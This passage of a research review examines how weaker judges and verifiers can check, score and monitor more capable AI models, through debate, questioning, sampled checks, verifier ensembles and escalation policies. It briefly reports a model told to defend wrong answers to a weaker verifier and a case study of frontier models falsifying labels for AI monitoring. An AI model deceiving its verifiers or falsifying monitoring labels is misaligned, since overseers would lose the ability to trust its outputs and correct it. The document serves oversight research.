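| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 36% / 6% | 39% / 5% | 67% / 5% |
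| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 64% / 17% | 51% / 1% | 78% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 60% / 35% | 30% / 4% | 53% / 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 60% / 5% | 58% / 7% | 58% / 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 68% / 21% | 62% / 16% | 57% / 12% |

Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. This score was 14.0 points higher with debate than with consultancy for each of the first two pairings, and 15.7 points higher for the third. The differences for the other two pairings were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

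Judges were usually too lenient. In 14 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format (counting a shorter debate with only the critic's first statement as a fourth format), at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted, even though most answers were right and so gave more chances for false alarms. Showing the two puzzle judges only the target's defence made them even more lenient. Adding the critic made them stricter again, and false alarms stayed rare.

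For Opus, debate caught slightly fewer errors than showing the judge the answer alone, but it cut the false alarm rate from 35% to 1%.

### When a critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better at recognising wrong answers than the judge is on its own, and the judge tests the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

One programming problem asked for a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. For a tree with n nodes, this total is at least 2n − 1, but the target's program accepted any total of n or more. When the judge saw only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a tree with three nodes, whose total must be at least 5, and found the error.

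The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. The target's program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, and the critic named that case. The judge then described a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent checking. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges had done some checking of their own in at least 78% of cases, whichever format they used. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Having a critic seems to have led it to check less. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it covered only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

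A judge must therefore at least be able to test a specific objection, but it doesn't have to find the error or solve the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but caught about 78% of the target's errors with the critic's help.

A critic helps a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the benefit of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The two judges did about equally well with the critic, so nearly all of the change came from the larger judge doing better without one. The benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points with the smaller judge.

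The critic's first statement provided nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairings that improved, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later arguments in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, judging an existing answer cost about 1.6 cents without a critique and 2.1 cents with one, while a full debate cost 5.9 cents. A second strong model that defended its own separate answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

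However, the critic is as capable as the target and may make the same mistakes. The Opus critic approved about half of the wrong answers that another copy of Opus had written. In the pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests the judge mostly adopted the critic's assessment. A weak judge can catch more errors this way, but few that the stronger critic also misses, and it has to rely on the critic being honest.

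### Questioning the target

A verifier can also question the target directly, without a second strong model. *Trust but Verify* tests this on multiple-choice questions:

1. The target chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that seems weakest.
3. After a challenge, the target defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
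4. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects, or after 12 turns, which counts as a rejection.

An answer counts as trusted only if the verifier accepts it and the target never changed it. The main measure is how much more accurate the trusted answers are than the rest.

On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5. The trusted answers were 59.0% accurate, compared with 31.0% for the rest. In the earlier example of Claude Haiku 4.5 checking Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trusted answers were 15.2% accurate, 7.1 points lower than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a leading model at the time of the test, so only the Claude pair has a clearly weaker checker.

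A verifier that knows too little can challenge right answers more often than wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it couldn't evaluate at all. The target is more likely to be right on familiar subjects, so this pattern lowers trust in its better answers.

Suppose there are 50 questions on subjects the verifier has some information about and 50 on obscure ones. The target is right on half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The verifier trusts 10 answers from the first group and 40 from the second, and within each group its choices are no better than chance. Of the 50 answers it trusts, about 5 + 4 = 9 are right, or 18%. Of the 50 it doesn't trust, about 20 + 1 = 21 are right, or 42%.

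A later paper by the same researchers, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), gives a 95% interval of −13.9 to +0.1 points for the Haiku result. Because the interval includes zero, Haiku's verdicts may have been uninformative rather than misleading, and nobody has tested the explanation directly. The researchers also counted separately how many of the target's right and wrong initial answers ended up trusted. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, has 198 questions.

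| Target | Verifier | Questions | Wrong answers trusted | Right answers trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
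| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, Haiku flagged 85% of Sonnet's wrong answers as untrustworthy, but also 33% of its right ones. On the harder exam, the same verifier was no longer useful. A verifier needs at least enough knowledge of the subject to ask a question that could expose a mistake. How much knowledge that takes depends on the exam questions as well as on the two models.

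*Trust but Verify* also compares verifiers on GPQA, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target throughout. The trusted answers were 97.3% accurate whether the verifier was Flash-Lite or the much stronger GPT-5.5-pro. But Flash-Lite trusted only 57% of the answers, and the rest were 90.7% accurate, so it was rejecting many right answers. GPT-5.5-pro trusted 75%, and the rest were 80.0% accurate. The accuracy gap between trusted and other answers was therefore 6.6 points with Flash-Lite and 17.3 with GPT-5.5-pro. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because the runs with GPT-5.5-pro allowed up to six attempts per question and the runs with Flash-Lite allowed one.

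With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, Haiku did better as a separate verifier than Sonnet did checking itself, even though Haiku is the weaker model. The gap was 32.0 points with Haiku and 13.6 when Sonnet played both roles in a single response. The later paper gives 42.4 points for Sonnet and Haiku on the same questions, so the gap with Haiku is large but its exact size is uncertain.

Questioning can also expose mistakes that the target repeats in every sample. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples on 12 GPQA questions. Haiku's questioning flagged 8 of these answers as untrusted, but it also flagged 27 right answers that Sonnet had given consistently.

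Zhang and colleagues tested a dishonest target by giving Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and telling it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. It accepted 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, but that difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. Those mistakes came only from questions that Sonnet found hard, while the lies covered the whole set, so these rates don't show that honest mistakes are harder to catch than lies. Other deceptive strategies might work better.

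### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier chooses its own questions, so it may not ask one that exposes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe a different protocol for answers that a verifier can check in parts. They have a human verifier in mind, but the mathematics also applies to a weaker model.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. This claim breaks down into a complete list of J requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The verifier picks one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, the verifier picks a violated requirement with a probability of at least 1/J. If it carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, then after n checks:

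chance that a schedule with a conflict passes every check ≤ (1 − c/J)ⁿ

This limit holds however capable or persuasive the target is, because its arguments can't change the list or the records. The detection rates of ordinary verifiers, by contrast, can fall as the target becomes more capable or persuasive.

However, the guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a verifier that carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 checks to bring the limit below 5%. Each check is also a chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake, and over 332 checks, a verifier whose mistakes led to rejections would almost certainly do so. In this case, it would be better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

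Other tasks have much more efficient checks. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices A and B gives C. Freivalds' check uses a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five checks, each with a new random vector, therefore miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for ordinary matrix multiplication.

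A verifier in such a protocol only needs to do one small check reliably. Most of the difficulty is in finding suitable checks, because someone has to show that they cover every way the answer could be wrong and that the formal claim matches what the user wanted to know. This is possible for schedules and matrix products, but nobody has a complete list of requirements for a research plan or an essay.

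### Combining many weak verifiers

If no single verifier is reliable, an operator can combine several. A simple average gives the worst verifiers as much influence as the best, but finding better weights normally requires many graded answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present a system called Weaver that estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree:

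1. The target writes many answers to each question, and every verifier scores every answer.
2. Weaver turns the scores into votes to accept or reject. It drops verifiers whose acceptance rates don't fit the difficulty of the questions, such as those that accept most answers to very hard ones.
3. It estimates each verifier's reliability from the pattern of votes.
4. It combines the votes into a probability that each answer is right, and chooses the answer with the highest probability.

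The third step needs graded answers for only 1% of the questions, often five to ten of them, to estimate the overall share of right answers, π. Let aᵢ be the share of right answers that verifier i accepts, and bᵢ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Weaver assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent. The covariance between two verifiers' votes is then:

covariance of verifiers i and j = π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

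With three verifiers, this gives three equations for three unknown differences. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the covariances are 0.06 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.03 for 1 and 3, and 0.02 for 2 and 3. Then:

(a₁ − b₁)² = (0.06 × 0.03) / (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36

The difference for verifier 1 is therefore 0.6. If it accepts half of all answers, it must accept 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If verifiers 2 and 3 also accept half of all answers, the same calculation gives 70% and 30% for verifier 2, and 60% and 40% for verifier 3. With more verifiers, Weaver searches for the values that best fit all the pairs at once.

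These estimates determine how much each vote counts. If verifier 1 accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that the answer is right are:

(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.14

This is a probability of 53%, so the most reliable verifier narrowly outweighs the other two. A majority vote would have rejected the answer.

The independence assumption is a weakness, because models often share mistakes. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 make the same errors, which raises their covariance from 0.02 to 0.06. The estimated difference for verifier 1 then drops from 0.6 to 0.35, and the estimate for verifier 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.69, so verifier 2 looks more reliable only because it shares errors with verifier 3. Adding verifiers also helped less and less in the experiments, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

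Each verifier must do better than chance, since taking the positive square root assumes that it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In *Weaver*, their article on the system, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual verifiers were right only 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. When 20 or more of the roughly 30 verifiers agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split.

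### Choosing an answer or judging one

Weaver's main results come from using 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters as verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. On four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, Llama's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, its most common answer 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers to the remaining questions was right.

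Choosing among many answers is easier than judging one, since a verifier can overlook most of the right answers as long as it recognises one. Suppose a verifier has an independent 10% chance of recognising each right answer, and gives all other answers the same lower score. Its AUROC for single answers is only 0.55. But if 20 of 100 answers are right, it has an 88% chance of recognising at least one and choosing it. If only one of the 100 is right, the chance falls to 10%. Weaver also had trouble on a set of very hard competition problems where few answers were correct.

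The increase from 68.4% to 87.7% therefore doesn't show how many errors Weaver would catch if the target gave one answer per question. Weaver's probabilities could serve as risk scores for single answers, but choosing the best of 100 answers doesn't test how well they would work. An operator who can sample the target many times may not need to judge single answers, but repeated sampling isn't an option for actions that an agent can take only once.

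The experiment also provides little evidence about verifiers weaker than their target, because many of Weaver's verifiers were about as large as the target. In a second test, the target had 8 billion parameters and the verifiers were no larger. Weaver's choice was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the most common answer. But Weaver reached 87.6% with the larger target by using verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't report how well the small verifiers would have done with that target.

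Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's probabilities from the question and the answer. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. Training it required no further graded answers. They trained and tested it on questions from the same datasets, so it may do worse on new kinds of questions. It can also repeat mistakes that Weaver's verifiers share, because it was trained on their combined votes rather than correct answers.

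## Can a weaker judge measure how often a stronger model is wrong?

A judge that can't tell which of a stronger model's answers are wrong may still help estimate how many are wrong, because researchers can correct the total for the judge's known mistakes. But the correction is unreliable when the judge catches few errors, and a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can replace at most half of the human grading. Weaker models have done better at the related task of predicting how capable newer models are by comparing their solutions.

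### Correcting the share of flagged answers

A judge here is a verifier whose verdicts people add up instead of acting on one by one. If e is the target's true error rate, then:

share flagged = error detection rate × e + false alarm rate × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (error detection rate − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. The judge's two rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have graded.

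Suppose a judge catches 17% of a target model's errors and wrongly flags 5% of the target's correct answers. If the judge flags 5.6% of all answers, the target's estimated error rate is (0.056 − 0.05)/(0.17 − 0.05) = 5%. This estimate is exact if all three inputs are exact, even though the judge misses about five in six errors.

If the judge flags 6.6% of the answers instead, the estimate rises to 13%. Dividing by 0.12 magnifies any inaccuracy in the share flagged about eightfold. For a judge that catches 80% of errors with the same false alarm rate, a one-point increase in the share flagged would raise the estimate by only 1.3 points.

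Even someone who knew both of the weak judge's rates exactly would need about 37,000 verdicts to estimate this error rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Grading by hand would take only 475 answers for the same precision. Verdicts are easy to collect, so getting 37,000 may be practical, but the judge's rates are also uncertain. If the calibration set gives a false alarm rate of 5.6% instead of 5%, the estimated error rate drops to zero. A calibration set of 1,000 answers can easily be off by that much, and those 1,000 grades would already give the target's error rate with a standard error of 0.7 points, without the judge.

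Reusing one calibration set for many targets would save work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge's rates are the same for every target. They often aren't. In *Variation in Verification*, for example, detection dropped from 68% to 17%. If someone measured the 68% on a weaker model and used it for the stronger one, with the same 5% false alarm rate, the estimated error rate would be (0.056 − 0.05)/(0.68 − 0.05), or about 1%, when the true rate was about 5%.

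### Why a judge can underrate better models

Evaluators sometimes use one model's answers as the answer key for others. Kim and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

There are two reasons for this. A wrong answer counts as right if the judge gives the same wrong answer, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge gets the question wrong. Therefore:

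judged accuracy − true accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the target is right

When the judge is wrong, a stronger target is often right and loses credit each time. A weaker target is rarely right in those cases, so it gains more credit from errors it shares with the judge than it loses, which raises its score. The table gives an invented example with a judge that is right on 80% of questions.

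| | Weaker target | Stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 77% |
| Only the target right | 5% | 13% |
| Only the judge right | 25% | 3% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 4% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 3% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 81% |

The stronger target's lead shrinks from 30 points to 17. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking can even reverse. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. Target A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and target B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. A disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and scores 95, while B, the better target, disagrees on 15 and scores 85. With real models the reversal was only partial, but the order of ten leading models on MMLU changed considerably when Llama-3-70B judged them.

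Judges that read the target's answers can have the opposite bias and make the target look much more accurate than it is. If a target is wrong 10% of the time, and a lenient judge catches 17% of its errors and wrongly flags 2% of its right answers, the judge flags only 3.5% of all answers. Since the bias depends on both models, Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge-target pair on questions with known answers.

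### At most half of the human grading

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human grading a judge can save if the evaluator calibrates it on the target itself. People grade a small random sample of the target's answers. The judge gives verdicts on those answers and on a much larger sample. One way to combine the results, called prediction-powered inference, is:

estimated accuracy = share approved in the large sample + (true accuracy − share approved) in the graded sample

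Suppose the judge approves 97% of 100,000 answers. In a sample of 500 that people also graded, it approves 98%, but people mark only 95% as right. The judge's approval rate overstates accuracy by 3 points in the sample, so the estimated accuracy for all 100,000 answers is 97% − 3% = 94%.

If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, this correction can add more noise than it removes. Taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the accuracy in the graded sample avoids this. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with the best weights, this average is at least as precise as any other unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) using the same data. They also showed that the share of human grading saved is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

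Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the target's answers. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human grades without such a judge therefore needs at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Most judges of a highly accurate target will meet this condition, because it covers any judge that is no more accurate than one that approves every answer. The table applies the ρ² limit to four invented judges of a target that is wrong 5% of the time.

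| Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Verdicts that are right | Most human grading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 91.1% | 1% |
| 80% | 10% | 89.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 95.0% | 47% |
| 80% | 1% | 98.1% | 63% |

A judge that catches every error but flags an equal number of right answers saves 47% of the grading, the most the theorem's condition allows for this target. Saving more requires verdicts that are right more than 95% of the time. The judge that catches 17% of errors saves almost nothing, while the one that catches 80% saves 20%, even though the first judge's verdicts are right slightly more often. How often a judge is right is therefore a poor guide to how much grading it can save.

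The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that people grade a uniformly random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. Judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts face a similar limit, at least with prediction-powered inference. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the target could save up to three-quarters of the grading. Dorner and colleagues therefore expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialised judge.

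In the experiments, the possible savings were usually well below half. They exceeded half on MMLU only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B increased the savings, but they stayed below half when it judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

### Accepting some bias for a steadier estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the target's error rate together with the judge's detection and false alarm rates, choosing the three values that best explain both the human grades and the judge's verdicts. It keeps each of the judge's rates within a range based on the human grades, because an estimate that is slightly off on average can still be closer to the truth most of the time if it varies less.

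For example, if people find 20 errors and the judge flagged 14 of them, the method restricts the detection rate to roughly 57% to 79%. This is a 75% credible interval: if all rates were considered equally likely before seeing the data, the true rate now has a 75% chance of being in this range. More human grades narrow the range. If the true rate is outside it, the restriction biases the estimate.

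Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of methods without these limits. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human grades. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of grades, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more grades. The method still needs people to grade some of the target's answers, and it can't fix a judge whose verdicts carry no information about whether answers are correct.

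### Predicting how capable the next models are

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) gives the judge an easier task, which is to identify which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. They took questions that the three strongest models from one half-year had all answered correctly, and used one of those three to judge solutions from the next half-year's models.

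1. The judge compares pairs of older models' solutions. The older models' abilities are known, so this shows how often the judge prefers the more capable model.
2. It then compares a new model's solutions with those of the older models, seeing each pair in both orders.
3. The researchers convert the new model's share of wins into an estimate of its ability.

The conversion assumes that the log odds of winning are proportional to the difference in ability. Suppose two older models differ in ability by 1 unit, and the judge prefers the better one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. If the judge prefers a new model over an older one 69% of the time, the odds are about 2.25 to 1. Since 2.25 is 1.5 squared, the log odds are twice as large, and the estimated difference is 2 units.

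The researchers compared these estimates with the new models' measured abilities on harder questions. Across 16 models and four subject areas, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26. Assuming that each new model was as capable as the average older one gave an error of 1.37, and asking the judge to rate solutions one at a time gave an error of 1.01.

These errors correspond to typical misses of about 0.5 and 1.2 units for the comparisons and the simple assumption. The ability scale comes from item response theory, which relates a model's ability θ to its chance of answering a question of difficulty b. Without guessing, the formula is:

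P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 and the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its true chance of success is 50%. Overestimating its ability by 0.5 units would give 62%, and overestimating it by 1.2 would give 77%. A predicted ability can therefore be turned into a predicted error rate, but only for questions of known difficulty, which the researchers estimated from graded answers.

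This method can work even when single verdicts fail, because the judge needs only a slight tendency to prefer more capable models, not the ability to find errors. Many comparisons average out some of its mistakes, and calibration on older models corrects for how weak the tendency is. In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking preferred GLM-5.2's solution to a quantum mechanics question because it included a derivation. The judge missed a mistake in the derivation, but GLM-5.2 was the more capable model.

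The same example shows how the method could fail if new models solve problems in a different style. When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, judges from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning only roughly halved the squared error. Older judges were also less accurate. On science questions, the error in predicting models from early 2026 was 0.25 with judges from the previous half-year and 10.39 with judges from 2023. More comparisons didn't always help, since a judge can have biases that don't average out.

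The simple assumption is also easy to beat because it ignores progress. A forecast that extended the recent trend would be a harder test. Even against the simple assumption, the method's advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. But within a half-year, the error didn't grow as the capability gap between new and older models widened, so a gap alone doesn't seem to make the method fail.

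### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods rely on human grades or answer keys, which become less reliable as questions get harder. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

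The problem is widespread in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to grading mistakes and only 19 to the models. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because it failed to recognize that this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. After the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

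Wrong reference answers also make judges look worse than they are. Suppose a target model is wrong on 2% of 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 5%. Assume their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. About 69 of the target's answers would then be marked wrong, but only 20 would actually be wrong. A judge that catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers would flag about 18 of the 69, so its measured detection rate would be 27% instead of 80%. As targets improve, a growing share of their apparent errors comes from the key, which could explain part of the low detection rates reported for strong models.

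Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, because a wrong answer that matches an incorrect reference answer still counts as right. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Also reviewing a random sample of the accepted answers would make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers had been accepted because they matched an incorrect reference.

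## What follows for monitoring systems more capable than their overseers?

A weaker verifier can help an operator decide which of a stronger model's answers to review, but its approval gives little assurance that an answer is right. Its value also depends on whether someone can tell if a flagged answer is wrong, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people and tools that check them.

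### From detection rates to a review workload

Suppose a weak target and a strong target each give 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a verifier wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. The table uses the detection rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for a single verifier, which caught 68% of a weak target's errors and 17% of a strong target's. The false alarm rate and the equal number of errors are assumptions.

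| | 68% of errors detected | 17% of errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 34 | 8.5 |
| Right answers flagged | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Total flags | 81.5 | 56 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 42% | 15% |
| Errors approved | 16 | 41.5 |
| Error rate among approved answers | 1.7% | 4.4% |

At the lower detection rate, reviewers have about a third less work but find only a quarter as many errors. The 56 answers they review still contain eight or nine errors, compared with about three in 56 random answers. But the approved answers are hardly more reliable than unscreened ones (4.4% wrong compared with 5%).

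Missed errors are a bigger problem here than false alarms. If the verifier wrongly flagged only 1% of right answers, it would raise 18 flags, nearly half of them on wrong answers. It would still approve 41 or 42 wrong answers.

### Accept, reject or escalate

The flags are useful only if a better check can settle them. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to rely on a cheap verifier and when to pay for a strong check, such as inspection by a person. The verifier gives each answer a score W, the probability that the answer is right. If one strong check costs 1, the three options have these expected costs:

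- escalate to the strong check: 1
- accept the answer unchecked: (cost of accepting a wrong answer) × (1 − W)
- reject the answer unchecked: (cost of rejecting a right answer) × W

The best policy chooses the action with the lowest expected loss for each answer. As W rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting grows, so the policy has two thresholds. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 50 strong checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running 4. The operator should then accept answers with W above 0.98, reject those with W below 0.25, and escalate the rest to a strong check.

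In the workload example, the verifier with the 68% detection rate approves answers that are right 98.3% of the time and flags answers that are right 58% of the time. The operator can accept the approved answers and escalate the roughly 82 flagged ones. With the 17% detection rate, approved answers are right 95.6% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the operator should escalate all 1,000 and the verifier does not reduce the number of escalations.

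This policy assumes that the scores are calibrated. For when they aren't, Kiyani and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The operator chooses what share of wrong answers may be accepted unchecked, say 5%. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the method raises the acceptance threshold by 0.95 of a step if the answer scored above it, and lowers it by 0.05 of a step otherwise. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. A similar rule for right answers adjusts the rejection threshold.

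The method also sends a random sample of confidently scored answers to the strong check. Otherwise, a verifier that gave nearly everything a high score would produce no evidence of its own mistakes. If the method checks one in ten of these answers, each result counts ten times as much, to account for the nine that weren't checked.

In experiments on small Sudoku puzzles, applying the strong check to every proposed digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The adaptive method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The adaptive method saved fewer checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while using the strong check throughout reached 63.5% with 2.8.

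The method's guarantee holds for any target, verifier and sequence of questions, but it allows the error rate to exceed the chosen rate by a margin that shrinks only as wrong answers accumulate. With a one-in-ten chance of a random check, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin after 50 wrong answers is more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Bringing the margin down to 10 points takes about 10,000 wrong answers, or 200,000 answers from a target that is wrong 5% of the time. Error rates in the experiments settled near the chosen rates, but the worst-case guarantee takes a long time to become useful for a very capable target because such a target is rarely wrong.

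The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers. If 10% of the target's errors are of an unfamiliar kind, the verifier could let through 60% of those and 10% of the rest and still meet a 15% limit.

The method treats the strong check as the truth. If a fallible person does the checking, the method guarantees only agreement with that person, and a wrong answer that convinces them counts as right. Debate or questioning could help a weaker checker somewhat, but neither is reliable enough to replace the truth.

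Without a strong check, the operator can't escalate answers and the thresholds can't adjust. The operator has to accept or reject every answer, and given the costs above should accept those that score over 0.926. With the verifier that has a 17% detection rate, the operator would then reject 47 or 48 right answers and accept 41 or 42 wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 95% among all answers to 95.6% among those accepted.

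### Where the grades come from

Trained predictors also depend on a better check, because they learn from graded answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that human checkers don't scale and that formal tools, such as the proof checker Lean, have limited uses. In an article on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic raises the possibility of models writing millions of lines of code that people can't understand.

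Imperfect grades add bias as well as noise. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and notice only the 20 with obvious slips. A predictor trained on these grades learns to treat the other 30 wrong answers as right. If the same people grade the test questions, the predictor may still score well, because its score depends on predicting which errors they notice.

Operators could train predictors on tasks with known answers and hope that the results carry over to other tasks. But tasks with known answers are often the easiest to check, so they may be a poor guide to the rest. Waiting for outcomes, such as whether a program fails in use, gives better evidence but may take too long, and some errors are never discovered.

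Other models could also do the grading, although they may repeat the target's mistakes or grade dishonestly. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes a case study in which frontier models falsified labels for AI monitoring.

For some kinds of work, even experts often disagree about the right grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions and 68% for judgments made afterward with strong confidence. For the 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, estimated agreement was 77%.

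Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, but it matched the researchers' preference on only 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Baig and colleagues could barely distinguish even the top score from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

Fable 5 is newer and stronger than the model that wrote the proposals, so a capability gap doesn't explain these results. The difficulty seems to come from the task, or from using people's preferences as the answer key. *TASTE* doesn't establish that the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

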